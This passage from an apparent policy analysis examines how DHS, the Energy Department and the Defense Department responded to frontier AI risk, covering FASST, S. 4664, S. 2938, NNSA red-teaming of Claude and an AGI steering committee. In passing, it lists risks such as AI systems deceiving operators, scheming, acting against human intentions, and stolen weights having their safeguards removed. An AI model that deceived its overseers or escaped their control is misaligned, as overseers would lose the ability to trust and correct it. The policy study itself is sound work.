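This omission matters especially for frontier risk. There is no known record of AI-enabled attacks on many power companies at once, so the case for preparing against one rests on the scale of the damage. An agency that estimates neither scale nor likelihood has no reason to rank a rare catastrophe above a common fault. DHS had warned in its threat assessment for 2024 that AI could enable "larger scale, faster, efficient, and more evasive cyber attacks" on pipelines and railways, but it did not require the sector agencies to estimate how bad those attacks could be.

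### The weapons study

DHS came closest to addressing frontier risk in its study of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Biden's order had also required this study. According to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, led by Mary Ellen Callahan, wrote it with help from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, academics and outside model evaluators. The office sent it to the president in late April 2024, around the deadline, and published the full text on 24 June.

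The office concentrated on chemical and biological agents. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) reported the office's finding that wider access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making attacks easier to plan and carry out. Callahan said in an interview for GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that "AI is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors".

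An attacker still needs a laboratory, which a chatbot cannot supply. But the office noted that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could let someone develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). It also said that AI could make existing weaknesses in biological and chemical security rules more dangerous. AI could also help defenders detect and prevent attacks.

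The office found that AI developers were already evaluating and red-teaming their own models. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, their methods differed, and much of the science is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. So one company's results might not be comparable with another's, and a model that refused every dangerous question might be useless to a biologist.

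The measures from the study that GZERO Media listed relied on cooperation rather than new powers for DHS. They included letting people report to the government without fear of prosecution and writing new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data. Much of the responsibility would fall outside DHS, on the developers who would have to come forward and on the researchers and agencies that hold the data. Callahan said the aim was to balance containing risk with encouraging innovation. DHS is not known to have asked for authority to test models or stop a release.

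### Why DHS settled on infrastructure

The president's order explains why the board and the weapons study existed, and much of why the board's subject was narrow. It does not explain the task force, which Mayorkas had created earlier and directed at similar practical uses. The order also did not prevent him from going further. The legal notice left the board's scope open, listing activities that the scope "can include, but need not be limited to".

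Mission fit explains the choice of infrastructure better than Wilson's autonomy theory. CISA shares that field with the sector agencies, and it presumably moved in because it already helped operators with security every day. Wilson's defenders could reply that CISA had a distinct job as national coordinator, which no other agency disputed.

The weapons study is harder to explain by mission fit. A department with an office for weapons of mass destruction should have wanted responsibility for finding out whether AI models help people make them, yet it studied the question only on the president's order. The reason may be that the office mostly bought detectors and helped local authorities prepare, and had no laboratories to match the Energy Department's. Budget-maximizing theory explains the case even less well. Congress had written an expiry date of December 2023 into the office's founding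 law and was keeping the office open with extensions, so Callahan had an unusually strong motive to ask for a large new AI programme, but no such request is publicly known.

DHS was cautious partly because it depended on voluntary partners. CISA had few powers to compel private companies, and it lost one of the most important in July 2023, when Congress let its security programme for high-risk chemical plants expire. CISA needed companies to share information about attacks, and AI developers could have stayed away from a board that accused them of endangering the public. This dependence explains why DHS preferred guidance to rules, but not why it focused on infrastructure, because the AI Safety Institute also needed the developers' consent and still examined unreleased models.

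DHS also lacked people who could evaluate a frontier model, and had to borrow expertise for the weapons study. But in February 2024 it announced plans to recruit 50 AI experts, and by the end of April it had thousands of applicants (DHS, 2024). It assigned its new AI Corps to priority projects across the department, most of which involved using AI. The institute, with far less money, had hired a specialist in testing models. The shortage of specialists at DHS was therefore partly due to its priorities.

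Concern for its reputation may have influenced the department's priorities. In April 2022 DHS announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which critics attacked as a threat to free speech. Mayorkas suspended it within weeks and closed it that August. Wilson would have advised against repeating anything like it, and the AI board was much easier to defend because it left out social media companies and promised practical help to pipelines and airlines. There is no direct evidence that Mayorkas chose its members for that reason. The episode explains the absence of social media companies better than the absence of frontier risk, which would not have revived the argument about speech in the same way.

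## The Energy Department's bids, 2023 to 2025

Of the four departments, Energy bid most openly for a larger role in AI. In 2024 its leaders proposed a national programme to build AI models for science, and two senators introduced a bill that would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for it. Frontier risk was a small part of both. The NNSA did the department's practical work on that risk, testing AI models for nuclear dangers, and published almost nothing about what it found.

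### What the department already had

The Energy Department grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and large-scale computing has been part of its work ever since. By September 2024 its 17 national laboratories had about 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers and the two fastest supercomputers in the world. Outside scientists could book time at 34 of its research facilities, which produce huge amounts of data. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had classified data on nuclear weapons that AI companies could not obtain.

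The national laboratories were making their case for AI before President Biden gave the department any work on frontier models. SIIA (2024), from a software industry association, cites a national laboratory's testimony to the Senate energy committee on 7 September 2023, almost eight weeks before Biden's order. The laboratories also briefed congressional staff that year, and a former aide who attended told Axios that the support under discussion was in the tens of billions of dollars over five years. The account comes from one unnamed person, but it suggests that the idea of a very large programme came from the laboratories, not the White House.

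By contrast, Biden's order required the department to set up its new AI office, to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies across its programmes and laboratories. The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies opened in December 2023 and covered biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors as well as AI. It coordinated other people's research and did not test models itself. According to FedScoop, its director, Helena Fu, also became the department's chief AI officer. She soon became the main public advocate of a much larger plan.

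### The FASST proposal

In May 2024 the deputy energy secretary, David Turk, announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. He asked his audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". The department published a roadmap on 16 July, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a set of slides for one of its advisory committees, describes the plan's four pillars:

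- Data: turn the department's classified and unclassified scientific records into sets that a model can learn from.
- Computing: build the next generation of energy-efficient supercomputers for AI, with industry.
- Models: train and test what the department called the world's most powerful integrated AI models for science.
- Applications: use the models to find new battery materials and drugs, and for national security.

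Each pillar depended on the one before it. Shaun Gleason, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told senators that people underestimate the work of organizing data, and sometimes labeling it, before a model can use it. The department would then need computers large enough to train the models. Finally, it wanted to connect its models to automated laboratories that run experiments without a person present, so that each round of results could help train a better model.

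The third pillar included safety. The department expected that building models at this scale would help it "predict and manage emergent behaviors", which are abilities or habits that appear in large models without anyone having designed them. The reasoning seems to be that researchers need large models to study such behaviors, and that only companies had them. The argument is fair, since companies keep many details of their best models private and few universities could afford to train one.

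But FASST's models would have differed from the ones that worried people. Fu told senators that commercial chatbots learn from text written by people across the internet, whereas FASST would train on scientific data from sources the department could trust. A model trained on measurements and equations may never learn to flatter or deceive a user, so what scientists learned from it about emergent behavior might not apply to commercial models.

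The department also presented safety mainly as a benefit of building the models. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions it at the end of a paragraph about batteries, electricity grids and fusion, where it says the same capabilities "will also be leveraged" for insight into large AI systems. The danger the department stressed was falling behind. In a fact sheet quoted in Dabbs's *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (2024), it warned that without FASST the country "stands to lose its competitive scientific edge".

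The president asked Congress for $455 million for the department's plan, more than 45 times the 2024 limit of $10 million a year for NIST's AI Safety Institute. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* quotes Divyansh Kaushik, then at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, calling FASST arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative yet. He thought $455 million was only a start and that the plan would need tens of billions over five years.

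### Doubts about FASST

Kaushik also worried about security. He said that if the department alone held powerful models trained on classified data, an adversary who broke into one of them could extract the secrets from a single place. He acknowledged that strong security could reduce that danger. Still, FASST would have created a new frontier risk in addition to those it might help to study.

Staffing was another problem. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory estimated that FASST would need "on the order of 2,000 more staff", according to SIIA. Fu told senators that companies paid AI specialists much more than the laboratories could, and Gleason said he lost people to American industry far more often than to foreign countries. Both thought the laboratories' mission would attract enough people to partly offset this. Kaushik, testifying beside them, said that well-equipped laboratories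 also needed top researchers.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such projects, was more dismissive. He put quotation marks around "AI-ready" data, added "whatever that means", and made the same comment about a promise to unlock clean energy sources. He could give no schedule because nobody had funded the programme. He found AI governance the most compelling outcome, which was one of the least developed parts of the plan.

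In September 2024 the department invited comments on FASST, including on its testing of models for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) urged it to test for technical risks, meaning harm that occurs without a malicious user, as well as for misuse. The group also suggested working with the AI Safety Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its advice implies that the department's testing was, or might remain, mostly about misuse, as one would expect of an agency whose experts study weapons.

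### What S. 4664 would have done

Senator Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia, chaired the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which oversees the department. On 10 July 2024 he and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican on the committee, introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664). The bill would have given FASST a legal basis and authorized up to $2.4 billion a year for five years, about five times the president's request. Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

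The senators defined alignment as the branch of AI safety research concerned with making systems do what people intend. That is close to how researchers use the word, and unusual in a bill about energy. But the definition mattered in only one clause, which required the department to start research within three years on AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness and alignment.

Their definition of frontier AI was less helpful. It covered "the leading edge of AI research that remains unexplored", including models more capable than the most advanced ones in existence, and any model with more than a trillion parameters. Read strictly, the capability criterion excludes every existing model, because a new model that beats all the others becomes the most advanced one in existence. The parameter threshold measures size, which is a poor guide to danger. The definition suits a department that wants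 to explore a field, but a regulator could hardly use it to decide which products to examine.

The parameter threshold also matched what the laboratories had been trying to do. Gleason told the committee that Oak Ridge had worked with Microsoft and the chip company AMD on software that could train a trillion-parameter model on its Frontier supercomputer.

The drafters copied the bill's definition of a foundation model almost word for word from the conditions that Biden's order had set for a "dual-use foundation model", including high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. They then told the department to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for science. Taken literally, the bill would have required Energy to build only models that were dangerous or easily made so. Nobody can have intended this, but the mistake suggests that the drafters were not thinking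 carefully about risk when they described the models.

They were more careful in the section on an AI risk programme. The department would have had to classify the risks relevant to its missions, including AI systems' ability to:

- reveal classified information or help to produce information on nuclear weapons
- assist with chemical, biological and radiological threats
- help to write malware that could threaten critical infrastructure
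- undermine public trust in AI or in national security
- deceive a human operator or act against the operator's goals
- act with little human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The last two describe loss of human control, which was not among the threats Biden's order told the department to test for. The energy secretary would have run the programme after consulting the Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, NSA and the director of national intelligence. Three months later, Biden's memorandum gave the central role to the AI Safety Institute instead.

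Still, the programme was limited. The senators told the secretary to "evaluate and mitigate" risks, but the only product they specified was the list. They gave the department no power to make a company hand over a model and reserved no money for the work, although the original bill set aside at least $240 million a year for eight new AI centres and another $240 million for education and training.

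The committee rewrote the bill in November 2024, and the table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Bill as introduced in July | Bill as the committee approved it in November |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the AI programme | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No sum |
| AI centres at the laboratories | At least eight, with at least $30 million a year each | At least eight, with no minimum; one should focus on applied energy |
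| Hiring | At least 500 new researchers | At least 500 new researchers |
| Risks to classify | Seven | Nine, adding vulnerability to hackers and to any other emerging risk the secretary identified |
| Foreign visitors to laboratories | Not covered | Counterintelligence policy and quarterly reports to Congress |

The committee kept nearly all the duties but removed the funding. It published no written report explaining why. Members who disliked the figure of $12 billion over five years may have been willing to accept a bill that left the amount to later negotiation.

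The new rules on foreign visitors probably reflect senators' main worry. At a hearing on 12 September, published as *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025), Manchin opened with a chart comparing Chinese and American research. John Barrasso, the senior Republican, spoke about Chinese spying at the laboratories. Others asked about electricity for data centres, quantum computing and visas for foreign scientists. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, was one of the few who asked about work on AI safety.

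Under the bill, the department was to develop methods for making sure that openly available science models were released responsibly, and other agencies and companies could decide whether to adopt those methods. The bill had no provision to "verify the safety of new large language models", although Manchin said at the same hearing that it would do so.

### Why the bill failed

The committee approved S. 4664 on 19 November, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The bill went on the Senate calendar two days later, the last step listed in FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

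The bill's most obvious problem was a lack of time, but it also had only one co-sponsor, Murkowski. Manchin had not run for re-election, so when he left the Senate the bill lost both its author and its committee chair. As Dabbs pointed out, the department also needed Congress to provide the money in an election year. The bill competed with the Senate Commerce Committee's plan for the AI Safety Institute. Each committee had backed the agency it oversees, and Senate leaders would have had to decide how the two plans fitted together.

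The chip and computer companies AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron signed a letter supporting the bill. They were likely to gain from a large federal order for supercomputers, so the letter is weak evidence that the programme was needed.

### Nuclear tests by the NNSA

Meanwhile, the NNSA was testing both open models and companies' proprietary ones. Fu told Hickenlooper that it had been doing so "for some time", and that it had been working on AI safety "even before the issuance of the AI executive order" because the issue was so important to its mission. Axios had described the testing in May 2024 as part of the response to Biden's order. Both accounts could be true if the order formally required testing that the NNSA had already begun.

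Fu had an interest in showing that her department was ahead, and she gave no dates. But if she was right, the NNSA is the clearest example in these years of an agency taking on a frontier risk without being told to. The State Department had commissioned a study of frontier risk before the order, but the NNSA used its own experts and examined actual models. The NNSA also started the work without waiting for FASST's money.

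Fu also said that the NNSA paired data scientists with specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons, who tried to make the models produce dangerous information. They used the results to compare the models' capabilities. She told another senator that the computing power used to train a model, the measure in Biden's order, was an imperfect guide to what the model could do.

In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2024 that NNSA experts had been testing its Claude 3 Sonnet model in a top-secret environment since April to see whether it would reveal information useful for making a nuclear weapon. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA published the results, with good reason. A report that a model gave a wrong answer about weapon design would help a reader work out the right one, and even a score on a secret test might show which questions matter.

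The public therefore cannot tell whether Claude gave a would-be bomb maker any real help, or whether Anthropic had to change the model because of the tests. Anthropic disclosed more about a related project. In August 2025 it announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the national laboratories on a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. It reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure measures how well the program recognizes suspicious conversations, not how much the underlying model knows about weapons or whether a determined person could get that knowledge by other routes.

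The department was willing to share some of its experience. In September 2024 Fu said it was negotiating an agreement with the AI Safety Institute and hoped to contribute the NNSA's expertise. It later joined the institute's TRAINS taskforce. But it kept control of testing AI models for nuclear risks, and Biden confirmed this in his October memorandum.

### A new name, a testing bill and the Genesis Mission

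The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies lasted ten months under the new president. In November 2025 the department reorganized, and the office became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, AIP reported. A new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum would lead the department's work on supercomputers and AI and, according to FedScoop, might take over some of the old office's functions. S. 4664 would have established the old office in law and directed it to study the misuse of new technologies. Because the bill was not enacted, the department could change the office's name and role by internal decision. The NNSA was largely unaffected, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

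On 29 September 2025, two months before the reorganization, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make the department a regulator of frontier models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require the department to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part, and could not release a system until they had shown that they were complying.

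FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* says the department could demand information including a system's code, training data, model weights and design details. Officials would collect data on "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries and scheming, in which a system hides its real aims from its users. The programme would also assess how close systems were to superintelligence, according to BillTrack50, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *S. 2938*).

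Almost all of this bill is about risk, though some of the risks it covers are narrower harms, such as damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs. It contains no general programme of AI for science. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it as a start on federal oversight. The department is not known to have asked for the role, and the Trump administration had set out a plan that July to remove barriers to AI development. A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's page shows no action since the day the bill was introduced, when the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

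Instead, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, ordering the energy secretary to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform and apply it to a list of national science problems. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a computer scientist, leads the work. In a letter to researchers quoted by Cho, he promised "the most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever built".

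Genesis resembles FASST in its data, computing, models and applications, and Lockwood's notes treat it as FASST's replacement. It lacks FASST's stated aim of understanding emergent behavior. Its security provisions protect the platform and its data, and it does not call for the department to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. The department has since invited research teams to apply for Genesis money, and Grantable's *The Genesis Mission* reproduces a call from six of the department's offices for projects on energy, environmental and nuclear problems. Genesis was still a programme of AI for science. A former manager in the Office of Science told Cho that the department's new offices might be a "performative" gesture to show that it shared the White House's priorities.

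### Why so little of the bid was about risk

The budget-maximizing theory explains the size of the bid. The laboratories reportedly discussed tens of billions of dollars, the department warned of national decline if Congress did not act, and likely suppliers wrote in support. Niskanen expected officials to promote demand in this way. However, the $2.4 billion came from two senators. The department welcomed their support but had White House permission to seek only $455 million.

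The theory can also explain why risk got so little attention. Testing a model for nuclear knowledge takes a small number of experts with the right clearances, while training a model on the scale of FASST takes buildings full of computers. An official who wanted the largest budget would therefore choose to build models. That official would also notice that the arguments that persuaded senators were mostly about China and scientific leadership.

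Mission fit predicts the same choice for a different reason. The laboratories exist to do large-scale science, so they treated AI as an instrument, much as they would a new accelerator. This theory also explains why the one risk the department worked on early was nuclear. It explains some of the bid's limits too, because FASST stayed close to subjects the laboratories already studied, whereas a department interested only in money could have offered to test every commercial model for every danger.

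Mission fit explains the department's bids less well on loss of control, a risk it predicts the department would neglect. The department briefly claimed that FASST would help it manage emergent behavior. The senators, rather than the department, listed deception and autonomous action among the risks to study. No public evidence shows the department testing for loss of control in these years, so the exception is small.

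Mission fit explains why the NNSA would begin its tests without an order or new money, and budget-maximizing does not. The size of FASST favours Niskanen's budget-maximizing theory, since a department interested only in its mission could have asked for less. Overall, mission fit better explains what the department wanted to do, and budget-maximizing better explains the scale of those plans.

Wilson's autonomy theory fits the nuclear work, where the department shared its advice but kept control. It fits the rest of the bid less well. At the September hearing, Manchin twice gave Fu an opening to complain that the National Science Foundation was duplicating her department's computing work. Both times she called the two agencies' roles complementary. Wilson would have expected her to defend her territory, and Niskanen would have expected her to ask for the money. She may have been following the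 rule that officials don't depart from the president's budget in public.

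## The Defense Department's AI offices, 2023 to 2025

Defense Department leaders did not publicly offer to assess frontier models for the whole government, though they had money and experience to draw on. The department spends more than $800 billion a year, far more than the other three departments combined, and its analysts have used machine learning on drone video since 2017. The leaders treated frontier models mainly as something to buy and use, and they worried about using them badly or adopting them more slowly than rival countries. Within the department, the NSA came closest to addressing frontier risk, as it wanted to stop foreign governments from stealing or corrupting American AI.

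### CDAO and Task Force Lima

In late 2021 the department merged several organizations, including its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, into a central AI office called CDAO, MeriTalk reports. The office began operating in June 2022 to speed up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. The official description in OODA Loop's *DoD CDAO's Task Force Lima to Explore Responsible Fielding of Generative AI* (2023) ends with the broad aim of safeguarding the nation against current and emerging threats. An ambitious chief could have stretched that phrase to cover a commercial model that helps someone make a pathogen, but there is no public sign that any chief tried.

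On 10 August 2023, almost twelve weeks before President Biden's order on AI, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima within CDAO. It would study generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. No earlier White House order is known to have required it, so it counts as a claim, but only to the department's own use of the technology. In her order, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hicks acknowledged "significant new risks" and asked for ways to reduce them. She gave the task force five aims:

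- Speed up promising projects.
- Connect scattered research and development efforts.
- Evaluate possible uses across doctrine, training, equipment and policy.
- Educate staff and build a culture of responsible use.
- Coordinate with other agencies, foreign governments, universities, civil society and companies.

Only the last aim extended beyond the department. It might have led to joint work on dangerous models, since Hicks mentioned the responsible development of generative AI as well as its use.

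Navy Captain Xavier Lugo led the task force, which included members from the armed services and the intelligence agencies. He invited staff to send in ideas for using the technology. Many of the ideas it explored were mundane. Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024) describes work on summarizing email. Lugo thought that people would learn the technology's limits only by using it. He worried about "blind spots", weaknesses that could spoil these everyday uses.

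CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published when the task force finished, lists the main technical problems with generative AI as hallucinations (confident false statements), answers that nobody can explain, security flaws, and a shortage of good ways to test the models. It advises leaders to use generative AI only where it suits the task, and to make sure users understand its limits before relying on it in safety-critical work.

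Task Force Lima also worried about leaks. An employee who types sensitive material into a commercial chatbot may be giving it away, so the task force recommended expanding two internal tools, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. Another concern was "classification by aggregation", in which facts that are harmless separately reveal a secret when combined. The Energy Department's nuclear testers face a similar problem, but the task force was concerned with how the military should handle its own data.

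The summary describes frontier models as products that the department should be able to license. It does not mention terrorists using a model to make a weapon, or a model escaping human control. CDAO linked the findings to Biden's October 2024 memorandum, but quoted only its instructions to use AI, not the part about testing models for dangerous abilities.

Hicks had asked how the department could use generative AI, so this omission reflects her question more than the members' private beliefs. The risks they did study were serious, since a false statement that would be embarrassing in an email summary could get people killed in an operational plan.

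### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

In December 2024 Radha Plumb, the head of CDAO, closed Task Force Lima and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. The task force had been due to run for 18 months. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* points out that it would then have reported in early 2025, after Biden's appointees had left. Finishing early let Plumb start the next stage herself.

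She planned to spend $100 million from the department's research and testing budgets for fiscal 2024 and 2025, divided as the table shows.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Awards to small and less traditional suppliers of generative AI | $40 million |
| Four pilot projects with frontier models | $35 million |
| Computing power and "sandboxes", where staff can test tools safely, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | $20 million |
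| Trials by military commands in a regular series of experiments | $5 million |

Two of the pilots would support military operations and two would improve office work. Task Force Lima had sorted hundreds of possible uses into 15 areas, eight military and seven administrative, ranging from weapons development to health records. CDAO would run the pilots in 90-day stages and pay for wider use of the tools that worked.

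The sum was ten times what Congress had let NIST spend on the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, but barely a hundredth of 1 per cent of the Defense Department's annual spending. It would have made little difference to officials seeking a larger budget.

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, Plumb told reporters that the cell would find out where the technology could "make our forces more lethal and our processes more effective". Six months later the cell's acting director, Jonathan Elliott, described the job as "pushing forward the adoption of frontier AI" and said the department must not lag behind industry, MeriTalk reported.

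Plumb warned that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster, and called this "a significant national security risk" (Clark, *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*). The natural response to an enemy adopting AI first is to adopt it sooner. If she had been worried about what the models themselves could do, she would have had more reason to examine them before anyone used them.

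Plumb compared safety to the idea that "better brakes make faster trains", meaning that good tests would let the department deploy models sooner. A model had to do what its users wanted and avoid what they did not want. Alignment researchers have a similar concern, but Plumb's team would test for it separately in each use. A model could pass its tests for summarizing medical records without anyone checking whether it could help design a pathogen.

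### The NSA's AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, a month before Biden's order. The center combined work the agency was already doing, and Nakasone placed it in the part of the NSA that cooperates with private companies on cybersecurity. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*, he wanted the center to use foreign intelligence and help develop guidelines, evaluation methods and risk frameworks.

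Nakasone defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). An enemy might plant false examples in the data a system learns from, trick it into a harmful action, or extract secrets from it. Nakasone also wanted to stop foreign governments from stealing American AI. He said the United States led the field but should not take its lead for granted.

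Preventing theft matters for frontier risk because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it for a cyberattack or to plan a biological attack, and the developer can't shut off the thief's access. But Nakasone's stated reason for preventing theft was the country's competitive position, which would lead the NSA to guard a valuable but harmless model as carefully as a dangerous one.

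His definition could also include loss of control, since a system that deceives its operators is "doing the wrong thing". But the threats he described all came from foreign governments, and a model might escape control without their involvement.

The NSA had therefore claimed a problem close to frontier risk without waiting for an order. Its expertise brought it closer in October 2024, when a memorandum from Biden assigned its AI Security Center the government's classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Congress also wrote the center into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, according to Lawfare. That same winter, supporters of the AI Safety Institute failed to get their own bill enacted. A year later, Congress told the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, which was close to what Nakasone had proposed.

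### Contracts with four AI companies

In June 2025 CDAO awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. On 14 July it announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for a range of military and administrative work. The combined $800 million is the most the department may spend and does not show how much the companies received.

In the announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, CDAO praised frontier companies for their efforts to address both the benefits and the risks of the technology. The office rarely mentioned the risks of frontier AI in general, and here it credited the companies it was paying with addressing them.

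Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the department had not assessed the systems properly. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she argued that military and safety-critical systems have always needed an independent check of what their makers promise. She accepted that some experimental contracts might not need one, but replied that CDAO had said these were for "critical national security challenges". The dispute was about whether the models were fit for military use, not whether they endangered the public.

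On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, the new administration's deputy secretary, put CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The office's chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, and some people saw the change as a demotion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Feinberg made the change to carry out the White House's instruction to drive AI adoption.

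He gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to CDAO's founding charter, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Michael also had 120 days to propose a future for Advana and the Maven Smart System, two widely used data systems that the office ran. James Q. Wilson would have expected CDAO's leaders to resist a new superior with the power to rewrite their responsibilities. CDAO (2025) publicly welcomed the move, but a subordinate office could hardly have openly opposed it.

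That December the department launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots to its whole workforce. ExecutiveGov reports that the platform passed one million users within two months, with chatbots from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic fell out with the department over limits on military use of its models, and the administration designated the company a supply chain risk in 2026.

### The steering committee ordered by Congress

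The department's broadest duty on advanced AI came from Congress. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people at any mental task. The idea became law on 18 December 2025 as section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, with the committee renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

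The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, several under secretaries and the head of CDAO. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the provision, which gives the committee six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
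2. Forecast how current and emerging technologies might lead to AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Analyse how putting advanced AI into the department's networks would affect military commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting it with attention to risk, including limits on misuse and ways for people to override it.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and develop defenses.

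The fifth task comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it covers only the department's own systems. The sixth covers large-scale attacks that a foreign adversary carries out with advanced AI. No task requires the committee to examine a company's model before its public release, or to consider a lone American who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

The law set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for creating the committee but gave it no staff or budget of its own. The committee must meet at least every three months, and its work ends on 31 December 2027. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

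In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the department had set up the committee or that it had met. The department did not have to announce either, so it may still have met the deadline. Basumallik and colleagues also warned that busy members might send subordinates, who would write a report that satisfied Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later.

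Other evidence from 2026 points to pressure from Congress more than enthusiasm in the Pentagon. In March Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. He wanted the committee to study whether AI could rapidly improve itself and how China might sabotage American developers or build advanced AI in secret (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy*, 2026). In May the new head of CDAO, Cameron Stanley, described targeting software, chatbots, drones and computing centres at length in written testimony to a House subcommittee (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He did not mention the committee, though he is a member by law. The hearing was about the department's technology plans, so he had a reason to mention it, but witnesses leave out many committees.

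Congress's mandate for the committee does not count as a claim to frontier AI risk by the department. A senator proposed it, and there is no public record of the department asking for it, although its officials may have helped behind the scenes. The mandate could become a claim if the deputy secretary assigned staff to the committee, extended its work to civilian models, or asked Congress to keep it after 2027.

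The same is true of section 1533, which orders a team led by CDAO to create a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. A system must have at least 500 users a year to count as major, and Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems might have fewer and escape the requirement.

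Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a better indication of what the department's leaders wanted in his AI strategy of January 2026. He told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that a model might fail to do what people intend. He published the strategy within weeks of Congress's order to study those risks.

### Secret assessments

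The department may have examined frontier threats in secret, in which case its public record is misleading. Hicks's order creating Task Force Lima is marked "Unclassified When Separated from Attachments", so the attached charter and coordination plan were presumably secret or otherwise restricted. NSA specialists also helped the AI Safety Institute test o1, and both the NSA and CDAO joined the institute's TRAINS taskforce. The Energy Department's secret tests of Claude became public only because Anthropic disclosed them.

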